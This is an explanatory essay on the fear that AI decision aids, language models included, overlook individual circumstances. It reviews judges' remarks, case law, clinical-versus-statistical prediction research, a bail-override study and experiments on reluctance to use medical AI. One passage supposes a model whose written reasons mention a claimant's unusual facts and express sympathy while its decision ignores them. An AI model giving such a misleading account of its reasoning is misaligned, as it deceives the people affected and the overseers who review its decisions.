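# Do AI Judges Attend to Individual Circumstances? The Public Fear and the Evidence on Language Models

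## The fear that an AI judge overlooks the individual case

Courts, hospitals and welfare offices have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise on decisions about individuals, and in some places to make those decisions. Many people distrust these systems, often saying that a machine will treat them as an average case and miss what is unusual about their situation. This worry developed around fairly simple scoring formulas, but people now extend it to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which work differently.

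A hypothetical claimant applies for a benefit with an income limit of 2,000 dollars a month. She earns 400.20 dollars a week. In most months she has four paydays and receives about 1,601 dollars, but the month on her form had five, which brought her to 2,001 dollars, one dollar over the limit. Over the year she averages about 1,734 dollars a month, well under the limit. The form has a field for monthly income but none for how often she is paid. A clerk meeting her in person might have asked about this, but software that works from the form alone rejects her, just as it would reject someone who earns 2,001 dollars every month.

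### What judges and commentators say

Several senior judges voiced some version of this fear in 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, the retired UK Supreme Court justice wrote that AI lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings", and that courts must check AI-generated material for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity" as well as accuracy. IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026) paraphrases a speech by N V Anjaria, a judge of India's Supreme Court, who said that AI can bring out patterns across hundreds of cases but cannot decide what to do in an individual one. In a May speech published by the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026), the Chief Justice of Victoria granted that a model may pick up something of the ethical judgment in past decisions, but argued that the process only "mimics"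 the way a person applies the law to individual cases.

Even AI enthusiasts share some of this fear. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is the senior civil judge in England and Wales, wants lawyers and judges to embrace AI. But he thought it arguable, in an October 2025 speech, that machines would never fully mimic human "empathy and insight" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *What a difference a year makes*). The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha gives this concern a philosophical basis (Legal Theory Blog, *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI*, 2026). Her ideal of judging builds on Martha Nussbaum's notion of "poetic justice", in which a good judge needs certain inherently human virtues as well as knowledge of the law.

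The Chief Justice of India, Surya Kant, said in June that AI "cannot determine outcomes, assess witness credibility, evaluate evidence or exercise judicial discretion", according to The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026). Draft regulations from the Indian Supreme Court's AI committee would bar AI from assessing witness credibility, flight risk, the likelihood of reoffending or eligibility for bail, as Kant explained in The New Indian Express' *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026). So at least part of the "cannot" is a prohibition, which isn't evidence of how well AI would do these tasks.

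Stephen Gageler, the Chief Justice of Australia, has a fear close to the opposite of this one, which is that AI will judge well. Answering a question after a lecture to Japanese judges in March, Gageler (2026), in *Australia’s Constitutional and Judicial System*, said that "there is very little that the judge does that AI cannot do better". He expects AI to reach fair outcomes, more predictable than those of human judges and at least as learned, and he called this his "true fear". He would still leave criminal punishment to people. He thinks it important that whoever takes away another person's liberty could lose their own for the same act, though he admitted that he could not articulate the point well. This objection would apply even to a machine that weighed every circumstance perfectly. Neilson (2026), in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, reported that Peter Quinlan, Chief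 Justice of Western Australia, has the same fear. Quinlan worries that law cut off from the conscious experience that produced it will become "inhuman".

Some people would prefer an AI judge. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) is the edited text of a speech that opened a debate at a media-law conference. It is credited to Claude, "as told to" the lawyer Zoe McCallum, and ends with a note that the views are not necessarily either author's own, so it is advocacy written for the debate. It still makes a serious argument, which is that an AI judge would have "read everything" and would forget nothing, whereas nobody can verify that a tired human judge has read all the papers. If that is right, the human judge is the one who misses details. But the speech relies more on consistency, which doesn't help the claimant with five paydays, because an office that refuses everybody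 at 2,001 dollars is perfectly consistent.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, found the speech incomplete for a related reason. In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) conceded that humans are far more biased than AIs but held that human judgment draws on a nuance that "systems dealing only in theories and abstractions" overlook. He argued that the brain has 86 billion neurons and that AIs are "still toys" by comparison. This is weak evidence, because the number of neurons doesn't show whether any particular system would have granted the benefit.

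### What people believe and what the systems do

Sumption makes two claims in his article that need different evidence. He argues that machines have no feel for people, and he predicts that the public will not accept an adverse decision from a machine as readily as from a human being. Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, by contrast, expects litigants to gain confidence once machine decisions prove at least as reliable as human ones, and thinks many may then prefer a cheap answer in minutes to a judge's answer after months or years. Surveys and experiments with members of the public can show which prediction is nearer the truth. But to learn whether a fifth payday would change a machine's decision, somebody has to give the machine the case with and without the fifth payday and compare the decisions.

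In 2019, researchers studying patients' reluctance to use medical AI used the term **uniqueness neglect** for the expectation that an AI will overlook what is particular to a person. The term is slightly misleading because it sounds like a fault in the machine. It refers to a belief about AI, which may be true of some systems and not others.

**Algorithm aversion** is a preference for a human decider over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Whether someone is averse in this sense therefore depends partly on how well the algorithm performs. A patient with a rare condition who insists on seeing a doctor is algorithm-averse only if the software would have served her at least as well. If the software ignores rare conditions, her choice is sensible. Attitude data alone therefore can't show that the public's reluctance is a mistake.

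General distrust of AI is less specific than the fear that an AI judge would overlook individual circumstances. The Chief Justice of Victoria cited a 2025 poll by the National Center for State Courts, an American organisation, in which 51 per cent agreed that AI would hurt state courts, 31 per cent thought it would make them more efficient and 18 per cent did not know. The 51 per cent endorsed a statement about mistakes that judges and staff fail to catch, and about trust in court decisions. A respondent could agree with that statement without thinking about individual circumstances.

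### Scoring formulas and language models

A scoring formula takes a fixed list of inputs, gives each a weight, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a formula for home care gives two points for each daily task that a person cannot do alone, three for a fall in the past year and one for living alone, and grants help at ten points. Two applicants each need help with three tasks, have each had a fall and each live alone, so both score ten. One has a sister next door who cooks every evening, and the other's nearest relative lives four hours away. Changing the weights would still give them equal scores, because the formula has no input for nearby relatives. The designers can add one, but they can only add questions about circumstances they thought of in advance, so the fear is correct for any circumstance not on the list.

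A language model has no such list. It is a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and answer questions. Its input is a sequence of words and parts of words, any of which can affect what it produces. An office could give it the benefit rules, the claimant's form and a letter in which she explains the five paydays, and ask for a decision with reasons. The model would receive her explanation even if nobody had foreseen the five paydays.

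A language model predicts what follows from the text it is given, including any unusual facts, so the likeliest ruling in an unusual case may well be an unusual one. Some people nonetheless suspect that prediction favours the average case. The Chief Justice of Victoria described AI as "anchored in algorithms that seek to predict the probability of various outcomes", and it is natural to infer that the most probable outcome is the usual one. The suspicion could still be right about a particular model if it has not learned to account for unusual facts in a given kind of case. Such a model might give the common answer whenever a case looks roughly like the common ones, and nothing in the general account of how these models work rules that out.

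A model can therefore have a detail in its input without giving it weight in the decision. It might mention the five paydays in its summary and express sympathy, which would make its written reasons look attentive, yet refuse the claim just as it would have without the letter. The office can also cause details to be overlooked by passing on only the fields of the old form, in which case even the most capable language model has no more information than the formula had.

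### Relevant and irrelevant details

A judge should not let every detail affect the decision. A detail is **relevant** if it should change the decision under the law, medical standard or policy in force, and **irrelevant** if it should not.

A patient with a sore knee asks whether to take ibuprofen when she already takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The warfarin is relevant because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, so a safe answer has to change. Her misspelling of "ibuprofen" is irrelevant. In England and Wales, a person normally has three years to sue over an injury, but for someone injured as a child the three years start at the eighteenth birthday. A claimant who sues four years after an accident looks a year too late until the court learns that she was sixteen at the time and is now twenty. Her age is relevant, but her move from Leeds to York since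 the accident is not.

The misspelling shows a drawback of free text. Spelling can't affect the result of a formula that has no field for it, but a language model receives the misspelling along with the mention of warfarin and, like a doctor, could in principle respond to the spelling instead of the drug.

Whether a circumstance is relevant depends on the standard being applied. If the benefits policy requires offices to average weekly pay over the year, the claimant's five paydays are relevant and the refusal is an error. If the policy counts whatever pay arrives in the calendar month, with no exceptions, the five paydays are irrelevant. The refusal is then correct, even if it seems harsh, and her complaint is with the people who wrote the policy.

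This works well where the standard is reasonably definite, but less well where the law leaves room for discretion. Sumption has that part of judging in mind when he writes that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". Two experienced judges may disagree about whether, and how far, a defendant's remorse should shorten a sentence. In such cases there may be no agreed answer against which to mark either a machine or a judge.

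### Where such systems advise or decide

A **decision aid** is a system that recommends, drafts or makes a decision about a person, whether or not a human signs it. The term is broad because it is hard to separate decisions a machine makes from decisions it assists. Vos called drawing this line for judicial decisions the problem he finds most difficult in this area.

Vos's examples involve people to different degrees. He said that the online marketplace eBay decides 60 million disputes a year and resolves 90 per cent of them without human intervention. In December 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for smaller construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews. China's model for criminal sentencing also involves a person. In a spring speech (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary,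 2026), Vos observed that a government may use AI to set someone's pension, and that a final court decision is then that person's last chance to challenge the amount.

In Australia, the argument is about the care of disabled and older people. Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, criticised the use of unaccountable algorithms to judge their needs. In August, Tarre (2026) reported in *Doctor unveils AI governance test for human parity* that the federal government was already under pressure over an assessment algorithm in aged care. Tarre was writing about a proposal by the doctor Andrew Rochford that organisations should compare a sample of their AI decisions with the independent judgments of qualified experts on the same cases.

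Courts are mostly more cautious. The Supreme Court of Victoria prohibits its judges from using generative AI, the kind that produces text, to decide cases, but lets them use it for summaries, chronologies and legal research. Gageler told the Japanese judges that Australia's High Court was about to test a tool for similar purposes. These uses may be harmless, but a human judge who relies on a summary will miss the fifth payday if the summary leaves it out. The Victorian court tells its judges not to treat such output as a substitute for reading the evidence.

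Vos doubts that human checking will work everywhere. He argued that if a judge receives 1,000 machine recommendations, economic and time pressures "will inevitably lead to judicial approval".

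## Whether decisions should be made case by case, and how well people do it

A judge who approves 1,000 machine recommendations under time pressure adds little to them. People who want a human in charge usually imagine a judge with enough time to notice the unusual case and decide it differently. Philosophers and courts have long argued that officials should decide this way. But psychologists, doctors and economists have tested how well people do it, and have mostly found that they do it poorly.

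### Equity and the death penalty cases

**Individualised justice** is the idea that officials should decide each case on its own facts, not only by the category it falls into. Its best-known precursor is Aristotle's account of equity in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. He argued that lawmakers have to write in general terms, but human affairs vary so much that a general law will always give the wrong result in some cases. In such a case, a judge should correct the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had known about the case. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent around the shape of a stone, and wrote that "the decree is adapted to the facts" in the same way.

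The claimant with five paydays is a good candidate for equity. Whoever set the limit at 2,000 dollars a month presumably wanted to exclude people who earn more than that, and would have made an exception for someone who went over it only because of when their paydays fell. To see this, an official has to know both about the paydays and the purpose of the limit. Aristotle's judge still applies the general rule in ordinary cases and uses equity only for exceptions.

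American courts took up the idea in death penalty cases. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court objected to death sentences that juries imposed with no standards to guide them. North Carolina responded by making death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. The Court struck down that law in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). Three justices wrote in the lead opinion that an automatic sentence treats convicted people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass". They also objected that juries under such laws had often refused to convict people who were plainly guilty, because they thought death too harsh. Juries were therefore still using discretion, but out of sight and without any standards.

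William Rehnquist, dissenting, pointed out that two identical defendants, convicted of murder on identical evidence, would now fare differently because one state had an automatic sentence and the other let the jury choose. He thought this as "freakish" as the arbitrariness the Court had condemned in 1972.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) dealt with a law closer to a scoring formula. Sandra Lockett had helped with the robbery of a pawnshop and, according to the prosecution's main witness, waited outside in the car. Nobody had planned to kill the owner, who died when he grabbed the robber's gun and it went off. Ohio law required a death sentence unless the judge found one of three things: that the victim had brought about the offence, that the offender had acted under duress or strong provocation, or that the offence was mainly the product of psychosis or mental deficiency.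 Lockett was 21, had played a minor role and had no record of major offences, and a psychologist thought her prospects of rehabilitation good. None of these factors was on the list, and the trial judge said he had "no alternative" but to sentence her to death.

The Supreme Court reversed the sentence. Four justices held that, in nearly every capital case, the person passing sentence must be free to consider any aspect of the defendant's character or record, and any circumstance of the offence, that the defendant offers as a reason for mercy. They objected to limiting those reasons to a closed list. The home-care formula, which has no input for nearby relatives, has the same flaw. In a footnote, the justices preserved the power of courts to exclude irrelevant evidence.

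Neither ruling gives the benefit claimant any rights. In both, the justices said individualised sentencing outside capital cases is a matter of policy, which legislatures may change. Part of their reason was that authorities can adjust a prison term later, for instance through parole, but cannot undo an execution. This reasoning applies well beyond criminal law. The harder a decision is to undo, the more important it is to consider everything relevant the first time.

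### The complaint about group data

In 2016 Eric Loomis made a similar complaint about a risk score. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The state said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending largely from a person's criminal history.

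Loomis argued, among other things, that the score described a group of offenders and not him. The other side could hardly dispute that description, since the developer acknowledged in its own guide that the tool predicts how groups behave. A defence expert compared it to how insurers price car policies. Someone who has never committed a violent offence can score high for risk of violence if he is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age, and has failed supervision before.

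In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It held that a judge may consider the risk score alongside other information, and that more information helps fit a sentence to the person. The court said that if the score had been the deciding factor, there would have been a real question whether his sentence was individualised. It told judges to remember that the tool can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. The state's corrections department already expected its staff to disagree with the score in about a tenth of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not account for.

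Some scholars think this compromise gives algorithms too large a role. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms in court are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. In her account, courts traditionally earned trust by looking carefully at the person in front of them, whereas an algorithm draws its authority from patterns in a population. The computer scientist Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines individual justice strictly, as assessing each case on its own merits, "without comparison to or generalization from previous cases", and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it.

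Any system that has learned from past cases, including a language model, fails to meet that definition, and a human judge might too.

### The defence of generalisation

The psychologist Gordon Allport raised much the same complaint as Loomis in the 1940s. He argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because he either will or won't. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl answered with the example of Russian roulette in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). Suppose you have to play once, and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. The gun either will or won't fire, but it would be mad to say the choice doesn't matter on the grounds that the odds describe groups of pulls.

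The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made the fullest defence of deciding by category in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). One of his examples is the American rule, since relaxed, that airline pilots had to retire at 60. The rule is in one sense unfair to the many pilots who still fly well at 61. Testing each pilot is the natural remedy, but it also relies on generalisation. An examiner who grounds a pilot for slow reactions does so because people with slow reactions have tended to fly worse, and this pilot may be an exception. There is a good case for using a test if it is a better generalisation than age, though testing also takes time and money.

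The same goes for judgments that feel purely personal. A magistrate who finds a witness shifty is relying on a possibly false idea of how liars behave. A doctor who thinks a patient "looks unwell" is comparing the patient with other unwell people they have seen.

A defender of Binns's position could reply that much of judging does not involve prediction. A judge who shortens a sentence because the thief was stealing food for a child is giving weight to a reason, not estimating odds. This is a fair point against treating every decision as a forecast, but the reason still applies beyond the single case. If need partly excuses this theft, it partly excuses the next one committed in the same need, and a judge who denied that would be showing favouritism. Likewise, under Aristotle's equity, the exception for the claimant with five paydays should cover every other weekly-paid worker in her position.

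"Individualised justice" can mean two different demands. In Binns's strict version, the decider must judge each case without reference to others, which nobody can do if Schauer is right. The justices in *Lockett* made a more modest demand, that the decider be able to consider any relevant fact, including one that nobody foresaw. People can do that, and researchers can test whether a given language model does.

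Schauer also argued, mainly in an earlier book, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), that permission to depart from a rule when the facts call for it is in practice permission to depart whenever the official believes they do. Officials are sometimes wrong about this. If they are wrong often enough, a crude rule that everyone follows will produce fewer bad decisions than letting officials make exceptions, even though the rule plainly gives the wrong answer in some cases.

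### The broken leg

Meehl, an American psychologist, explained when to make an exception to a statistical rule in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a sociologist has an equation that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema on a given night from facts such as age, academic subject and introversion. It gives Professor X a 90 per cent chance of going. If the family doctor then mentions that Professor X has just broken his leg, a sensible sociologist would disregard the equation for that evening.

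The equation could not account for broken legs because its author fitted it to records of many people on many evenings, and too few of them had a leg in plaster to estimate a weight for it. The person who overrides the equation knows from elsewhere that people with freshly broken legs stay at home (in 1954, a broken leg also meant a cast that would not fit between the seats). Overriding is right here because the observer can be certain that the leg is broken, and because a broken leg keeps people at home almost regardless of everything else.

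Most unusual facts are weaker evidence than a broken leg. Suppose the equation predicts that 1,000 people will go to the cinema, each with a probability of 90 per cent, and 900 of them go, so it makes 100 errors. Twenty of the people who stayed at home had broken a leg, and an observer who overrides the equation only for those 20 reduces the errors to 80. A second observer makes the same 20 corrections but also overrides the equation for 150 people who have a cold or have had a bad week. Only 80 per cent of these people go out, instead of 90, but that is still 120 of the 150. She corrects 30 more errors but makes 120 new ones, which brings her total to 170, much worse than the equation's 100.

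The colds were real, the equation left them out, and they made an evening out less likely. But an 80 per cent chance is still a good reason to predict that someone will go. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a new fact justifies reversing a prediction only when it moves the probability past one half. If one mistake is much worse than the other, as with releasing a dangerous prisoner, the threshold is different, but the new fact must still move the probability past it.

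People who look for decisive exceptions, like a broken leg, tend to find too many. Nearly every case has something distinctive about it, and once people notice it, they can easily imagine why it would matter. Experience doesn't necessarily correct this, because people remember the times the exception did matter, such as when a man with a cold stayed at home, and in many jobs they never learn how the other cases turned out.

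The example applies less well to decisions about entitlement. Deciding whether the claimant's pay averages less than 2,000 dollars doesn't require a forecast. If the policy requires averaging, her five paydays certainly change the answer, however rare such cases are. A single fact can often change the answer this way in the law on benefits or limitation periods, so broken-leg cases may be more common there than in predicting behaviour.

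### Clinical and statistical prediction

Meehl's book also compared people with formulas. In a typical study, a clinician and a formula each predict something that investigators can check later, such as whether a patient will respond to treatment or a parolee will reoffend. The clinician combines the information in their head, and the formula combines it by fixed arithmetic. Meehl found about 20 such studies by 1954, and the formula nearly always did as well as the clinician or better.

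Later research found much the same. In a 1996 preface, reproduced in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5 per cent of 136 studies favoured the clinician. The full review, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, which William Grove and colleagues published in 2000, gave figures slightly more favourable to clinicians. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data, which is a problem for anyone who trusts a face-to-face meeting to bring out what a form omits.

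Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* showed in 1979 that even formulas with crude weights, such as the same weight for every input, can beat expert intuition. The most likely explanation is that formulas are consistent. An expert may know which facts matter but weigh them differently from one day to the next, and this variation reduces accuracy more than the expert's finer sense of the weights improves it.

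These studies are strong evidence about forecasting from a common set of facts. They are weaker evidence about cases decided by a rare fact, because most of them gave the formula inputs that someone had already chosen as useful, and a few such cases among hundreds of ordinary ones barely affect an average. A person could be less accurate than the formula overall and still notice a decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

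### Doctors and the lives of their patients

The physician Saul Weiner has tested whether doctors notice when a patient's circumstances should change the treatment. He calls it a **contextual error** when a treatment plan would suit the textbook patient but not the actual one, because of something in the patient's life such as money, work or caring for a relative. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues published the main experiment in 2010 as *Contextual Errors and Failures in Individualizing Patient Care*. They trained eight actors to pose as patients and sent them to 111 internists at 14 practices in the Midwest. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors.

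Each actor followed a script that came in four versions. The first was a routine complaint for which standard treatment was right. The second added a medical hint, the third added a hint about the patient's life, and the fourth added both. In one case, a man whose asthma had got worse remarked that things had been tough since he lost his job. If the doctor asked about this, he explained that he could no longer afford his brand-name inhaler. The textbook response, a higher dose, would not have helped him, and the right plan was a cheaper drug.

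| Version of the case | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| Plain | 73% |
| Medical complication | 38% |
| Complication in the patient's life | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Doctors followed up 63 per cent of the medical hints and 51 per cent of the hints about the patient's life. They usually had to ask in order to reach a correct plan, but asking was often not enough, because some doctors heard the explanation and prescribed the standard treatment anyway. The cases were few and scripted, and the internists were volunteers who may not be typical, although volunteers would probably be more careful than most.

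Doctors showed a similar pattern with real patients, and the omissions were associated with worse outcomes. In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (2013), Weiner and colleagues studied visits that patients had secretly recorded, and were able to follow up 157 circumstances that should have affected care. When the doctor's plan took the circumstance into account, the problem later improved 71 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it did not. This part was observational, so the more attentive doctors may also have been better in other ways.

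The 2010 experiment has the with-and-without design that a test of machines needs. But its 22 per cent should not be compared directly with the score of a language model that reads a written case, because the doctors had to notice a passing remark and ask about it. A model given a summary that mentions the unaffordable inhaler can skip that step, which is the hardest part of the task.

### Bail judges who override a risk score

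Weiner's doctors missed relevant facts, whereas judges who set bail have acted on irrelevant ones, as Meehl's example predicts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in which 62 judges in a large American city decided whom to release before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. The economists call either outcome misconduct.

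For each defendant, the judge received a report with a risk score, a recommendation to release or detain, and other facts that did not go into the score. These included a description of the charges, the defendant's address and sometimes a note about mental illness or a threat to a witness. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

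You can't judge those overrides by misconduct rates alone, because a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct even if the judge is no better at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

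Some of those 80 had stayed in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have missed a hearing or committed a new offence if released. To get around this, the economists used the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random. The most lenient judges released nearly everybody, so their records show roughly how an unselected group of defendants behaves. The economists extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants below any given score. For defendants as a whole, they estimated it at 14.7 per cent.

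At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked much alike on the facts it used. They differed in how they used other facts. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct. After hearing that an unrelated defendant had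 been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became less willing to release the next defendants they saw. In the chart published with NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), their release rate falls by about 12 percentage points within two work periods, while the better judges show no such drop.

Outside pressure has a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and went back to normal soon afterwards, with little change in defendants' misconduct. The way a court presents the risk score also matters. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reported that in Kentucky, adding a bail recommendation to the risk prediction changed judges' decisions although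 the predictions stayed the same.

The bail study measured how well judges spot exceptions from written reports, so it doesn't show that meeting a defendant is useless. Judges in that city generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which was held over a video link and usually took less than five minutes. Bail also has an unusually narrow legal aim. In sentencing, a judge may properly consider mercy and what the offender deserves as well as risk, so a formula that predicts only rearrest would be a poor way to evaluate those decisions.

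Angelova and colleagues summarize mixed results from other professions. Hiring managers who often overrode a test ended up with worse recruits, and most departures from the guidelines for a common heart-rhythm disorder were not justified by any measurable difference in how patients respond to treatment. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

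### What one may fairly ask of a model

Neither a model nor a human judge can be expected to judge a person without generalising from others. The demand in *Lockett* is reasonable, provided that weak or irrelevant facts do not change the decision. The weaker judges paid plenty of attention to individual circumstances, and this made their decisions worse. In other experiments, federal judges have let sympathy for a party influence their rulings on points of law. A model that reacts to more details than a human does is therefore not necessarily a better judge, although one that never departs from a rule is also flawed.

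AI judges should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, working from the same file and in the time they actually have. Many objections to AI judges assume that the human alternative is patient and perceptive. Some people are, and about one bail judge in ten had real skill at finding exceptions. But a defendant can't choose to come before that judge, just as the asthmatic patient can't choose the doctor who will ask about his job.

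Matching the average official is nevertheless a low standard where the right answer is known. A wrongly refused claimant is harmed even if a clerk would probably have made the same mistake. Evaluators should therefore measure both the model's error rate against the correct answers and the human error rate on the same cases. They should also examine how the errors are distributed, because sixty-two judges have different weaknesses, whereas one model serving a whole city would repeat the same oversight in every similar case. That oversight would do more damage until it was corrected, but it would probably be easier to find and correct than one judge's habit.

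For some people, accuracy alone would not settle whether machines should judge. The lead opinion in *Woodson* rested partly on reliability and partly on respect for the person facing death, and a machine might reach the right sentence without meeting the demand for respect. European law has moved towards a right to a human decision, although Huq (2020) notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. Huq prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would make accuracy central again.

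Counting errors doesn't work for discretionary decisions. If experienced judges would give anything from two to four years for the same burglary, we learn very little from a model giving three. A more informative test is to add a fact that all of those judges would treat as a reason for leniency, and check whether the model shortens its sentence, and by about as much as they would.

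## Experiments on patients' reluctance to use medical AI

Patients often have some say in where they take a health problem. Researchers can therefore describe a doctor to some people and a machine to others, and compare how many in each group would use the service. Most do this in a **vignette experiment**, in which people judge a short invented case and the researchers randomly vary one feature of it. The case usually says only that an AI is involved, so the answers show what people expect from medical AI, not how it behaves.

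### The experiments behind the term

Three business-school researchers, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, introduced the term "uniqueness neglect" in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They first tested whether people are reluctant to use medical AI. In study 1, each participant read about either a human provider or an automated one with the same record of accuracy. Participants were less likely to want the automated provider. In study 2, participants said they would pay more to switch from an AI to an equally accurate human than to switch from the human to the AI.

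In Study 4, participants weighed the type of provider against accuracy and price. They chose several times among three providers, whose accuracy was 81, 84 or 87 per cent and whose price was 20, 40 or 60 dollars. Conjoint analysis uses such choices to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a provider's appeal when the others stay the same. In a later reply to critics, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reported average scores of −29.78 for being automated, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for price. They interpreted these as showing that the type of provider mattered most, with accuracy a close second and price a distant third.

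But individual scores for automation varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 52. If those scores followed a bell curve, about 28 per cent of participants would have preferred the machine, other things being equal.

The researchers attributed the reluctance to uniqueness neglect. In study 5, participants who saw themselves as more unique were also more reluctant to use medical AI. This is consistent with the researchers' explanation, but a sense of uniqueness can't be randomly assigned, so people who feel more unique may also differ in other ways that explain their reluctance.

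In Study 6, Longoni and colleagues tested the explanation with a **mediation analysis**, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. For example, switching from a doctor to an AI might raise people's worry about being overlooked by one point on a scale. Among people who read about the same provider, each extra point of worry might go with half a point less willingness to use it. The analysis would multiply the two and attribute half a point of the lost willingness to the worry. The researchers found that uniqueness neglect mediated the reluctance in this sense.

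Mediation analysis cannot prove that the worry causes the reluctance, because the researchers randomised the provider and not the worry. People who dislike medical AI for another reason, such as the lack of anyone to answer for its mistakes, may rate it poorly on every question, including the one about individual attention. The analysis would then give much the same result even if the worry did not cause their reluctance.

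### Three changes that removed the reluctance

The last three experiments are better evidence for the explanation because each changed something that should affect the worry. The reluctance disappeared when the AI's care was described as tailored to the patient (study 7), when participants were choosing for an average person instead of themselves (study 8), and when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision (study 9).

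Uniqueness neglect is probably part of why people hesitate to use medical AI, because it explains all three results. Each result has other possible explanations, but none of them explains all three. Calling a service "personalised" may make it sound more advanced, people may take less care over a stranger's treatment than their own, and a doctor with the final say also gives patients someone to blame.

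The personalised AI in study 7 differed from the ordinary one only in how the researchers described it. They did not build a system that took more account of the patient, or show that one existed. A clinic could get the same effect by labelling a simple scoring formula "tailored to you". And if a model did change its advice on learning that a patient couldn't afford his inhaler, this would not make patients more willing to use it unless they had heard that it could do so.

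In NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*, Bonezzi, one of the researchers, recommended "enhancing the perceived personalization of care delivered by medical AI". That may well lead more people to use it, but it helps patients only if the care is in fact personalized. Mou, Xu and Hu (2023), in *Uniqueness neglect on consumer resistance to AI*, found that uniqueness neglect also had a weaker effect on resistance when an AI made more use of gaze and when it was physically further from the user. Neither gaze nor distance has anything to do with whether the system uses the facts of a case.

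### The dispute about accuracy

A better record of accuracy might not persuade people to use an AI if they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them. Longoni and colleagues tested this in studies 3A, 3B and 3C, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants compared a human provider, X, with provider Y, which was another human for some participants and a computer for others. Y's record was equal to X's, slightly better or much better. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a preference for Y.

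Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resisted medical AI even when they knew it performed better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, took the published averages and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. These are the ratings from participants who compared a doctor with a more accurate computer:

| Service | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
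|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

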